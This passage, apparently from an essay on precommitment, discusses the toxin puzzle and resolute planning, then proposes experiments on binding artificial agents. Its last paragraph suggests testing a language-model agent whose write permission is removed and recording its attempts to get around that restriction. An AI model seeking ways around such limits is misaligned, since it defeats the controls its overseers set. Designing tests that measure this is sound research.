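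The case for building a resolute planner is strong if the machine is reliable. Suppose the illness is as bad as losing $10,000, and the machine reads the agent's program correctly with probability q. A program that drinks whatever happens gets $1,000,000q − $10,000 on average, while one that refuses gets $1,000,000(1 − q). The drinking program does better if q is above 50.5 per cent. It would then be the better program by the standard of bounded optimality, even though drinking gains the agent nothing by the time it drinks.

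That program would also drink if it learned at noon that the toxin was lethal. A safer rule is to reconsider only after learning something the plan did not account for. The agent would then refuse a lethal toxin but drink the original one, since it knew at midnight exactly what situation it would face in the afternoon. The same rule would make the agent in the first example wait for the 10.

### Evidence from artificial agents

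The case for binding artificial agents rests almost entirely on proofs and invented examples. Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan prove theorems about idealised agents, as do Lattimore and Hutter, and Bratman offers the unrestricted rule for machines as a conjecture. None of these works reports an experiment with a working program. Lattimore and Hutter's remark about game programs is a general impression, and the figures of 90 and 60 per cent in the loading-bay example are assumptions.

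To measure those quantities for a particular agent, a designer could first run it on the same choices with a short and a long time limit, and record how often the better option changes between the two. The designer could then compare four versions of the agent: one that chooses late, one that keeps its early choice by default, one that cannot change it, and one that can change it only when an outside signal allows. For a language-model agent, an instruction not to edit a file is only a default, whereas removing its permission to write to the file takes the option away. The test should also record attempts to get around the restriction, because an agent that spends its time looking for another way to edit the file may lose more than it would have by choosing badly.
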